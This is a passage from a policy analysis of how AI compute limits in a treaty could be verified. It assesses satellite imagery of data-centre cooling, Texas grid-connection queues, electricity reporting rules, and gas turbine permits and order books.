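| Nvidia GB200 | Abilene, Building 1 | 1,230 | 88,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 720 | 51,000 |
| Older Google TPUs | Omaha, Building 1 | 510 | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Horinger | 480 | 34,000 |
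| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei | 190 | 14,000 |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest. A verifier who suspected cheating could not safely assume that a company was using the chips it is supposed to have. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with GB200s, the site would have about 208,000 H100e, and the building could look the same from above. A cautious verifier would assume the best chips the owner could have obtained, which gives an upper limit, though often one far above the true figure.

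The number of empty racks is also uncertain. At Horinger, Epoch AI scales its estimates down to match the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, about 76 per cent. If all the racks at Horinger were in use, the estimates would be nearly a third higher.

### How close the estimates come

Google's Omaha site provides the neatest match. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

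144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent, but both are cooling capacities. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each building at only 79 MW, and with the default PUE for Google, a whole building would use about 95 MW. Cooling capacity should normally lie between those two figures, but here it is more than twice the larger one. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their rating. An analyst who put 210.5 MW straight into the formula would have overestimated the IT power by more than a factor of two. The Omaha match therefore supports only the step of estimating cooling capacity from the fans.

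Epoch AI has six sources for Abilene's power, some direct reports and others based on its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that the six finished buildings totalled 618 MW. Epoch AI points out that this is exactly six times the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. The agreement between the two companies is good evidence that 103 MW is right, but it doesn't test the satellite method.

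Colossus 2 in Memphis is a better test, because SpaceX had to describe it in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of IT equipment. SpaceX's filing gives about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster. The analysts take that phrase to mean the power of the AI servers alone, so they multiply it by the 1.14 overhead to get 239 MW of IT power. On that reading, the chiller estimate was 16 per cent too low. If SpaceX meant all the IT equipment, it was only 5 per cent too low. By June 2026 the estimate from cooling was about 850 MW of IT power, against 946 MW calculated from the filing. The chip count is a less independent check, because Epoch AI's notes from late 2025, which 404 Media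 quoted, already gave 110,000 GPUs and cited Elon Musk's posts.

Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's estimates fall between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value where it has one, and that they were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. Manufacturers' specifications allow a much larger error, up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the owner runs the equipment. The reported range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because many of the reference values are themselves estimates and the analysts adjusted the model after seeing them, which reduced the largest error. A fairer test would use sites that the analysts did not use to adjust the model.

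Their additional analysis suggests that 80 per cent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. If a treaty capped sites at 100 MW of IT power and a verifier estimated one at exactly that, the true figure would probably be between 71 and 140 MW, with a one in five chance of falling outside that range. An estimate from images could justify questioning the owner, but would hardly justify an accusation unless it was far above the cap. If the treaty capped compute instead of power, uncertainty about the chips would add to this uncertainty.

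Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS accepts that images cannot show the chips but argues that they are still useful for broad estimates of capacity. The checks so far support FAS on power capacity, at least for large American sites with visible cooling, but Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chip type.

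### Where the method has gone wrong

The worst published error came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which also have large fans but evaporate no water and remove much less heat for their size. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a 50 per cent overestimate might have gone unnoticed.

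The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling is hard to see from above. Analysts have to use other evidence, such as permits or company statements. A rival state could choose a similar design to prevent this kind of estimate, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips pack more power into less space.

Analysts can also estimate a site's power correctly but be wrong about what it is used for. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the analysts had counted five ordinary data centres and a large weatherproof tent as AI capacity. In April 2026 an industry expert told them that the five data centres were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the tent was not for AI. Epoch AI then reduced its projection for the finished site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The images had not changed, so the analysts might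 not have found the error without the expert.

In September 2025 the owner of Colossus 1 removed some of the chillers and began installing cooling towers, though the chips may have stayed in place. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's compute from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it in November. The site's usable compute may really have fallen if some chips had to be switched off. But the estimate measures how much computing the cooling could support, so it would have misled a verifier who wanted to know how many chips were inside. The restored figure corresponds to 340 MW of IT power, which is roughly consistent with the more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic announced when it rented the whole site in May 2026.

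Forecasts have been less accurate than measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later estimates are between April and June for Colossus 2 and around the start of November for Abilene. Even the dates of past events can be uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene have been running since late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports, citing a Crusoe press release, that they were still not online in June.

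### Checking announcements against images

Satellite images are more reliable for checking whether a company has built what it announced. The FAS study followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. Khazna planned twenty halls of 5 MW each and expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. It also said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms this. The image shows the outline of the site and a dark strip that turned out to be the start of a road.

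On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground to the east. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August, when the eastern end was still open. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same April update, the company gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase", which fits the images much better than the original date.

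FAS reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The photographs were taken on a flight made for this purpose, though a sharp satellite image would also have been enough to count the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October shows 12 turbines.

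Musk has also announced capacity before it was visible. On 17 January 2026 he posted that Colossus 2, the world's first gigawatt training cluster, was operational. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only about 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true figure were twice that, the largest error that manufacturers' specifications would allow, it would still be well below a gigawatt.

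These cases are encouraging for verification because the discrepancies are much larger than the method's usual error. But in these cases the company either claimed too much or built openly in front of its neighbours, whereas a state breaking a compute limit would want its site to look smaller than it was. FAS suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders have laid out the floor for racks, from which an analyst could estimate the site's eventual capacity. This only works if someone is taking pictures in those months and clouds don't block the view.

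### Heat and moving fans

Ordinary satellite images give only a few clues about whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, where Epoch AI had no permits, its analysts looked for coloured smears on the cooling-tower fans. These appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves in between. In March 2026 the analysts also saw condensed water vapour above some towers at Building 1, but none at Building 4, where a crane still stood over the roof. They judged Building 4 to be running in May, once its fans showed the smears and cars had appeared outside. Such signs show that some cooling is on, but not how much of the building is in use. FAS notes that an analyst can count the fans but cannot tell how fast they turn.

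Thermal cameras record the heat directly. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene in late 2025. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm. SynMax had prepared this report by early December, but Epoch AI lists Building 2 as fully operational on 24 December. Both can be right if the building was running before it was fully operational. SynMax also cites a trade source reporting that both buildings were online on 31 July, two months before Crusoe announced that the site was live.

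The images show that equipment inside was producing heat. SynMax overstates this when it calls the warm exchangers definitive evidence of AI work on Nvidia's GB200 chips, because it took the chip type from Crusoe's announcements. Epoch AI also uses drone images to find out when a site starts operating, but a verifier would need permission to fly a drone over a rival state's territory.

A thermal satellite would not need permission to observe a data centre. The British company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. FAS considers its 3.5-metre pixels sharp enough to show useful features of buildings and infrastructure. SatVu claims much more in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a marketing article for investors. The company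 promises to show when a data centre goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which substations and cooling units are under load.

SatVu's evidence for this is weak. Its main example is an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) says shows which parts are active and which are dormant. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from the company's previous satellite, before its camera failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the picture. The image makes it plausible that thermal imaging can distinguish running equipment from idle equipment. But the Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, so the example also shows that heat alone is not enough to tell an AI data centre from a mine. SatVu's promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is also doubtful, because thick cloud blocks infrared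 light.

Turning a thermal image into megawatts would be harder still. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Satellites that measure the absolute temperature of the sea compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air, but their instruments have much coarser resolution. The same correction would presumably matter for a roof or a chiller. Even with an accurate temperature, an analyst would need to know how much air was flowing through the chiller to calculate the heat it removed.

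## What do grid connection requests and electricity reporting show?

A data centre's utility meters how much power the site uses so that it can bill for it, which satellite images rarely show. The utility also learns about the site long before it opens, when the developer applies for a grid connection. Outsiders can see totals of these applications in some places, but almost none of the meter readings.

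### Getting a connection

Texas's grid connection process is unusually well documented. ERCOT (2026) defines a large user as a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW. The developer applies through the local utility, which passes the request to ERCOT. Until this year, an information form was enough to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Engineers then simulated how the new site would affect voltages and power flows on the grid. If ERCOT approved the studies and the developer met the contractual and financial conditions, the last step was permission to energise, or start drawing power.

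ERCOT had built its system for studying connection requests to handle 40 to 50 projects, but in 2025 it received 225 new requests. Engineers studied them one at a time, so each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects that were further along.

In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a process for studying projects together, starting with Batch Zero. Applicants had until July to submit their existing studies and a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would behave during a disturbance on the grid. Projects that ERCOT classes as "base load" keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. Those classed as "studied load" may get all or part of the capacity they requested, or have to wait. Excluded projects go to a later batch. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told Texas legislators that each project would get a megawatt allowance for each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers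 would then have to post financial security and prove that they control the land.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data-centre connections until ERCOT had audited the applicants. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid. ERCOT issued conditional classifications a month later, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). Applicants must now answer questionnaires and swear to their answers, using forms published on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page. ERCOT aims to report on the audit by 10 December. The answers could be more useful for tracking compute than the queue, because the governor also asked for information about on-site generation and cooling technology.

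### How long the queues are

In April 2026, ERCOT's queue contained 445.8 GW of requests, of which only 5.9 GW was running, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Utility Dive put the queue at 233 GW in December. By August the governor's figure was 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, but the categories in Vegas's presentation a few days earlier add up to 498 GW. The 24 GW difference equals twenty sites the size of Abilene. The record demand on the whole ERCOT grid, set in July, is 91.1 GW.

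Requests are even more out of proportion at Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area. It had 293 GW of data-centre requests at the end of September, nearly nine times its record peak demand of 33.3 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Oncor submitted only 45 GW of projects to the new process.

PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, has no comparable central queue for new demand. Its utilities receive the applications and ask PJM to add large projects to its annual forecast. In the January 2026 forecast, summer peak demand rises from about 156 GW to about 222 GW over ten years, largely because of data centres. The forecast and the Texas queue measure different things, because the forecast already leaves out many projects that planners consider unlikely.

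Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of the Texas queue that developers will build. In May, ERCOT (2026) told regulators that the utilities' data implied peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. It proposed adjusting those figures either by a historical "realization rate", the success rate of earlier projects, or by counting only projects that qualified for Batch Zero, and it preferred the second method. The projects that looked eligible in July still came to about 205 GW, more than twice the record demand.

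Outside forecasters also cut the totals heavily. *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, by the consultancy Ascend Analytics, starts from what appears to be an older forecast, in which utilities reported 208 GW of total demand by 2030. ERCOT reduced this to 138 GW. Ascend expected 120 GW after allowing for delays and assuming that 55.4 per cent of proposed large loads succeed. That percentage applies to projects backed by contracts or letters from company officers, so it would be much too high for the whole queue.

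Queues for new power plants have a longer record. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect across the United States, and found that developers had built only 13 per cent of what entered the queues from 2000 to 2020. This rate may not hold for data centres, because power plants fail for different reasons, such as being unable to sell their electricity at a profit. At 13 per cent, the April queue in Texas would produce 58 GW, compared with 247 GW at Ascend's rate.

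The public information also differs between the two kinds of queue. Grid operators usually list proposed power plants individually, with their location, capacity and fuel, whereas ERCOT publishes totals for large customers. According to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a site that turns those totals into a dataset, the only public record is a series of slide decks. An analyst can therefore learn that Texas has hundreds of gigawatts of requests, but not which locations to check in satellite images.

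### Why requests exceed what gets built

Developers often apply for grid connections in several places for a data centre they intend to build only once. They also apply before they have a tenant, because a connection can take years and guaranteed power makes a site worth more. Some are speculating and may never find a tenant. Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, quotes the chief executive of Vistra, a large power-plant owner, saying that speculation had inflated queues across the country and "especially in ERCOT". The claim is fairly persuasive because Vistra benefits when investors expect high demand.

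ERCOT may also approve only part of a request. It then moves the remaining megawatts to the category "No Studies Submitted", according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). The queue can therefore still include capacity that a study has failed to support. Approved projects also take time to reach full demand. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) describes 17 large loads that were due to start this year and had passed every step except permission to energise. Together they would reach 6.6 GW over about five years.

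Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities for the full amount. Their queues grow by a combined 1,500 MW. Each megawatt of facility power supports about 880 H100e, given the chips and cooling overhead assumed for Abilene. An analyst who counted every requested megawatt would therefore forecast 1.32 million H100e. If the developer then builds only 300 MW, the site will hold 264,000 H100e, a fifth of the forecast, even though every application was for a real project.

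The table shows the same conversion for the whole April queue, assuming that data centres make up 90 per cent of the megawatts at every stage and that they all run AI on the same chips as Abilene.

| Requests counted | Power | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 445.8 GW | 353 million H100e |
| Leaving out those with no studies submitted | 124.8 GW | 99 million H100e |
| Contractual and financial conditions met, or further along | 31.1 GW | 25 million H100e |
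| Permission to energise | 9.1 GW | 7.2 million H100e |
| Observed running | 5.9 GW | 4.7 million H100e |

The first figure is about 75 times the last, a much wider range than the one caused by not knowing the chips. Even the last figure is probably much too high, since these customers include bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres. But the 5.9 GW itself has a better basis than the rest, because it is the sum of each project's measured peak. ERCOT must therefore have a peak for every site, which would give a verifier a minimum for that site's power capacity.

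Queues can also miss compute because they don't show the full demand of sites with their own power plants, and the Texas process only covers sites of 75 MW or more. In April, utilities there knew of 157 planned data centres and cryptocurrency sites below that size, totalling almost 8,800 MW, or an average of 56 MW each. If each H100 uses 1 kW and runs at 40 per cent of peak performance, a 56 MW site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 52 days. ERCOT has since asked utilities to update this list, and its audit also includes a community impact review of sites of 25 MW and above. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports on the wider survey.

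### Who can read the meter

Utilities meter the electricity they sell to each large customer, and grid operators can usually obtain the readings for planning or settling accounts. The readings cover the whole site, so they include cooling and may combine several tenants. Maksimov notes in *Information Is Power* that most large loads lack real-time monitoring equipment, so engineers investigating a sudden fall in demand have to use recordings made nearby.

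Very little of this information reaches the public. Technology companies often build through subsidiaries and ask local officials or utilities to sign non-disclosure agreements. In *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, Sattler (2026) describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had to combine private databases, news reports and utility filings to estimate demand from data centres. The work was slow and expensive, and the results quickly became outdated.

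Companies' own reports seldom show how much electricity their data centres use, because most give one figure for the whole organisation. Amazon's total, for example, can combine data centres with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data-centre operators, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data-centre use separately.

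Operators say that the details are proprietary and that disclosing locations would create security risks or help competitors. The security argument is weak for a gigawatt site that anyone can photograph from above. The commercial argument is stronger, since a rival could use monthly readings to work out how quickly a company was adding chips or how much of its capacity stood idle. But a regulator could still collect the readings in confidence.

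### What governments require

The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364. They must report their installed IT power, total energy use, energy used by IT equipment, water use, waste heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. An analyst with these figures could calculate the PUE instead of guessing it. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips a site has or which models they are, and data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures.

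Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets connection rules for sites of 75 MW and above. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose backup generators. They must also tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in Texas if approval of one would lead them to change or withdraw another. This should expose many duplicate requests within Texas, but not those in other states. Real commitments can still add up to a very large total. One utility, AEP Texas, says that 41 GW of planned additions have contracts that comply with the law.

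In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider standard procedures for connecting customers with loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission grid. The proposal covered study deposits, proof that a project was ready and payment for grid upgrades. These rules would probably make queues more accurate but would have little effect in most of Texas, where FERC has limited authority over the grid.

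The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, is more concerned with how data centres behave once they are connected. In both Texas and the eastern United States, demand has suddenly fallen by about 1,500 MW as data centres switched to backup generators. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, urging grid companies first to collect detailed information about computing loads. The alert did not bind data centres, but NERC has since begun drafting standards that would require their owners to supply data. Sattler notes that this data would remain confidential.

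The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has the most direct interest in consumption. Its voluntary pilot covers 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area, and collects data on electricity, energy sources, servers and cooling. The annual survey the EIA proposed in November would cover much smaller sites than the Texas process does.

The smallest site covered by each rule matters for a compute limit. The table uses the same assumptions about H100s as before.

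| Rule or proposal | Smallest site covered | H100s at that size | Possible training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas connection process | 75 MW | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Federal connection proposal | 20 MW | 20,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| EIA's proposed annual survey | 1 MW | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW of IT power | 500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site large enough to exceed the highest proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would fall under all four. A site just large enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time would fall under none, though it would come fairly close to the European threshold.

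### The survey that miners stopped

In early 2024, EIA tried to require 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to submit monthly electricity data. Emergency approval from the White House budget office let it skip the usual public comment period. EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price would encourage more mining while cold weather strained the grid.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February. They argued that EIA had not shown the kind of emergency the Paperwork Reduction Act requires, and that companies would have to give up confidential information or risk penalties. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. EIA settled within about a week. It abandoned the emergency survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and went back to the normal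 procedure.

The case was mainly about whether EIA could skip the public comment period, and it did not establish that the agency lacks the power to demand such data. EIA has run compulsory surveys of power plants for years. The normal procedure requires 60 days of public comment and then another 30 while the budget office reviews the survey. The draft treaty discussed earlier would give states only 120 days to gather their chips and hand over a register, so most of that time could pass before EIA sent out any forms. A government that joined such a treaty would need a law that authorised the data collection in advance.

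In a paper published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in June 2026, Maksimov wants Congress to pass a law of this kind for energy planning. The paper compares today's lack of data with that during the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government depended on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not tell how severe the shortage was. It proposes a compulsory EIA survey with separate figures for IT equipment, cooling, on-site generation, and training and inference. EIA would combine and anonymise the answers before publishing them. The paper also recommends that large data centres fall under NERC's reliability standards, which would give grid operators better models and consumption data.

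### Fields that would make the data useful for compute

None of these rules was written to limit AI. Grid planners need to know how much power a site may suddenly demand or stop using, and they care little whether that power runs GB200s or older chips. A compute verifier would need the number and model of the AI chips at each site and the dates the owner installed or removed them. Each site's report should also name the parent company and the tenants who use the chips. Separate meters for IT equipment, cooling and on-site generation would remove much of the guesswork in converting power to compute.

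Chip counts and meter readings would be most useful together. If an operator declares 20,000 chips like those at Abilene, the chips and other computing equipment would need about 42 MW of IT power, or 58 MW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.4. If the meter records a peak of 90 MW, the site has enough unexplained power for about 11,000 more chips. There might be an innocent explanation, such as ordinary servers in another hall, but an inspector would know what to look for. The split between training and inference that Maksimov wants would be harder to check, because a company could misreport it without changing its total electricity use.

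The verifier would also need to receive site-level figures. The EU's confidentiality rules, and those NERC is drafting, would prevent routine disclosure to a foreign government, so an agreement would need to provide for it explicitly. A state could alter its utilities' readings before sharing them, so inspectors at a declared site might also install their own sealed meters on the incoming power lines and any on-site generators.

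## What do gas turbine orders and on-site power plants show?

A data centre that generates its own electricity may appear in utility records as a small customer or not at all. But its developer still has to buy generators, arrange fuel and, in most of the United States, get an air pollution permit. Records of these steps are informative about an individual site, but much less so about how much compute the whole industry is adding, because most gas turbines go to buyers other than data centres.

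### Why developers build power plants, and what they install

Developers mostly build on-site power plants to save time, since a large grid connection can take years. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) calls off-grid plants "bridge power" because they typically keep a site running until its connection is ready. According to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026), Siemens Energy, a large German turbine maker, told analysts in June that customers would pay extra for early delivery because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". This helps explain why many sites use small generators that waste more fuel than a utility's plant.

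Large gas turbines are fixed machines that can each produce hundreds of megawatts. Aircraft-derived turbines are adapted jet engines, small enough to arrive on trailers. The 29 that Crusoe ordered from GE Vernova average about 34 MW. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a truck engine, and often produce only a few megawatts. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Steam turbines, the oldest of these technologies, are also coming back. According to Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, developers are buying factory-built boilers and steam turbines because a gas turbine ordered now might not arrive until 2032.

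The table gives a plausible size for one unit of each kind and how much training it could power in 100 days, again assuming that an H100 needs 1 kW and runs at 40 per cent of its peak.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Training in 100 days | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 400 MW | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | A power station with a tall stack and large air intakes |
| Boiler and steam turbine | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A boiler house with a stack, plus cooling towers or condensers |
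| Aircraft-derived turbine | 34 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A long box or trailer with a short stack, usually in a row |
| Reciprocating engine | 2.5 MW | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A container, or a hall with a line of thin stacks |
| Fuel-cell cabinet | 0.3 MW | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | One of many identical cabinets, with no stack |

A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need nine aircraft-derived turbines, which are easy to photograph and hard to buy secretly. One fuel-cell cabinet or a hospital's diesel generator could power enough chips to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Tracking power equipment can therefore help only with the higher limits.

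Analysts can usually learn more from air permits about turbines and engines than about fuel cells, which emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that regulators worry about. Steam plants need their own cooling, sometimes from air-cooled condensers like the machines that Epoch AI misidentified at Fairwater. An analyst working from images who mistook a power plant's condensers for the data centre's cooling would overestimate the number of chips.

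### From a power plant to an estimate of compute

An on-site plant's capacity can be well above what the computers use. An off-grid site needs spare turbines, because one may be under repair when another fails. To supply 100 MW from 34 MW turbines, three would be just enough, and two spares would be prudent. Counting all five would give 170 MW, an overestimate of 70 per cent. The percentage error tends to shrink as sites grow. A 1 GW site would need 30 of these turbines, and adding four spares would give 1,156 MW, an overestimate of 16 per cent.

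Estimating a site's size from its turbines is harder when it also has a grid connection. At Abilene, the connection and the turbines that Cleanview attributes to the site are each about 1.2 GW, so adding them would double the site's apparent size. Counting only the turbines that Crusoe had finished by January 2026 would make the site look less than a third of its planned size.

Gas use is better evidence of what a plant generates. A 1 GW plant that turns 38 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity burns 2.6 GW of gas, or roughly six million cubic metres a day at about 38 megajoules per cubic metre. The gas supplier has to meter this to bill for it, so its readings could replace the missing electricity readings. But the analyst would need to know the kind of plant. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, can reach about 60 per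 cent efficiency and would generate over 50 per cent more electricity from the same gas.

A plant of this size also needs a large pipeline. Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) lists pipelines and local permits among the biggest obstacles to new gas power. Both leave records, and an open pipeline trench is visible from above.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

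The best-known dispute over on-site power began with the 35 turbines at xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), working with the civil rights organisation NAACP, put their combined capacity at 421 MW. None of the turbines had an air permit in spring 2025. xAI and the county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one.

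The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the turbines were on and that xAI was storing the rest. SELC then published thermal images in which 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. An analyst who relied on the mayor's statement could therefore have missed 18 turbines, which at the average size of 12 MW could supply about 217 MW. Assuming a PUE of 1.4 and the 1.39 kW per H100 that Epoch AI's figures imply for this site, that would run about 111,000 H100s, slightly more than Colossus had in September 2024. This is an upper estimate, because a hot turbine isn't necessarily running at full power.

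The 15 permanent turbines that the county approved in July 2025 have a total capacity of 247 MW. In a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that portable turbines count as "nonroad engines" and so don't need the usual permits.

xAI placed the turbines for Colossus 2, its data centre in Tennessee, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would therefore have missed most of its on-site power. Mississippi's regulator also let temporary turbines run without permits. In February 2026, Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, published thermal drone footage of more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. The state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March, totalling about 1.2 GW. In April, the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the turbines it had run without permits.

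That permit would have given a good estimate of the site's IT power. Dividing 1.2 GW by a PUE of 1.4 gives 857 MW, 9 per cent below the 946 MW that Epoch AI calculated from SpaceX's filing. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the calculation leaves out both spare turbines and grid power.

The exemption for temporary equipment is a more serious weakness for verification than the state line. At 1 kW per H100, the 421 MW in Memphis could have powered enough chips to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 70 days, long before the 364-day exemption expired. A country that relied on air permits to enforce a compute limit would have to require them before the first turbine started. In Memphis and Southaven, lawyers and journalists gathered the missing evidence with aircraft and thermal cameras, which a rival state could keep out.

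### How large the order books are

Orders could give much earlier warning than permits or images. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines. All three publish the size of their order books, but they don't all count the same things.

GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of firm gas turbine orders and slot reservations in July, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year. A slot reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule before the customer places a firm order. Reservations made up 56 GW of the April total, leaving 44 GW of firm orders (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

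Siemens Energy's usual figure leaves out reservations, so GE Vernova's headline figure this spring made its own order book look far larger, even though Siemens Energy had about 16 GW more in firm orders. Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of orders at the end of March. In the following quarter it booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, which brought the total to 69 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Including reservations, it expected to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September.

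| Maker | Reported in | Order book | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | April 2026 | 100 GW | 44 GW of firm orders and 56 GW of reservations |
| GE Vernova | July 2026 | 116 GW | Firm orders and reservations |
| Siemens Energy | June 2026 | About 60 GW | Firm orders |
| Siemens Energy | August 2026 | 69 GW | Firm orders |
| Mitsubishi | August 2026 | 35 GW | Large turbines; reservations not specified |

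The Mitsubishi figure, from Penrod (2026), *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, is the least clear of the three. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives the same 35 GW but also says that the company's turbine backlog rose from 23 GW to 32 GW, and does not explain the difference.

Delivery dates for gas turbines have moved back quickly. In January, Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) described GE Vernova as sold out through 2028. By July the company had filled more than half of its capacity for 2031. Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years.

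The autumn results are harder to interpret. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on 28 October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. Yet Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reports that the company's orders nearly doubled from a year earlier, to $29.3 billion. These reports can both be true because the dollar total includes grid equipment and wind turbines as well as gas. GE Vernova had also said in July that it expected to turn many reservations into firm orders in the second half of the year, which raises the value of orders without changing the gigawatts under contract.

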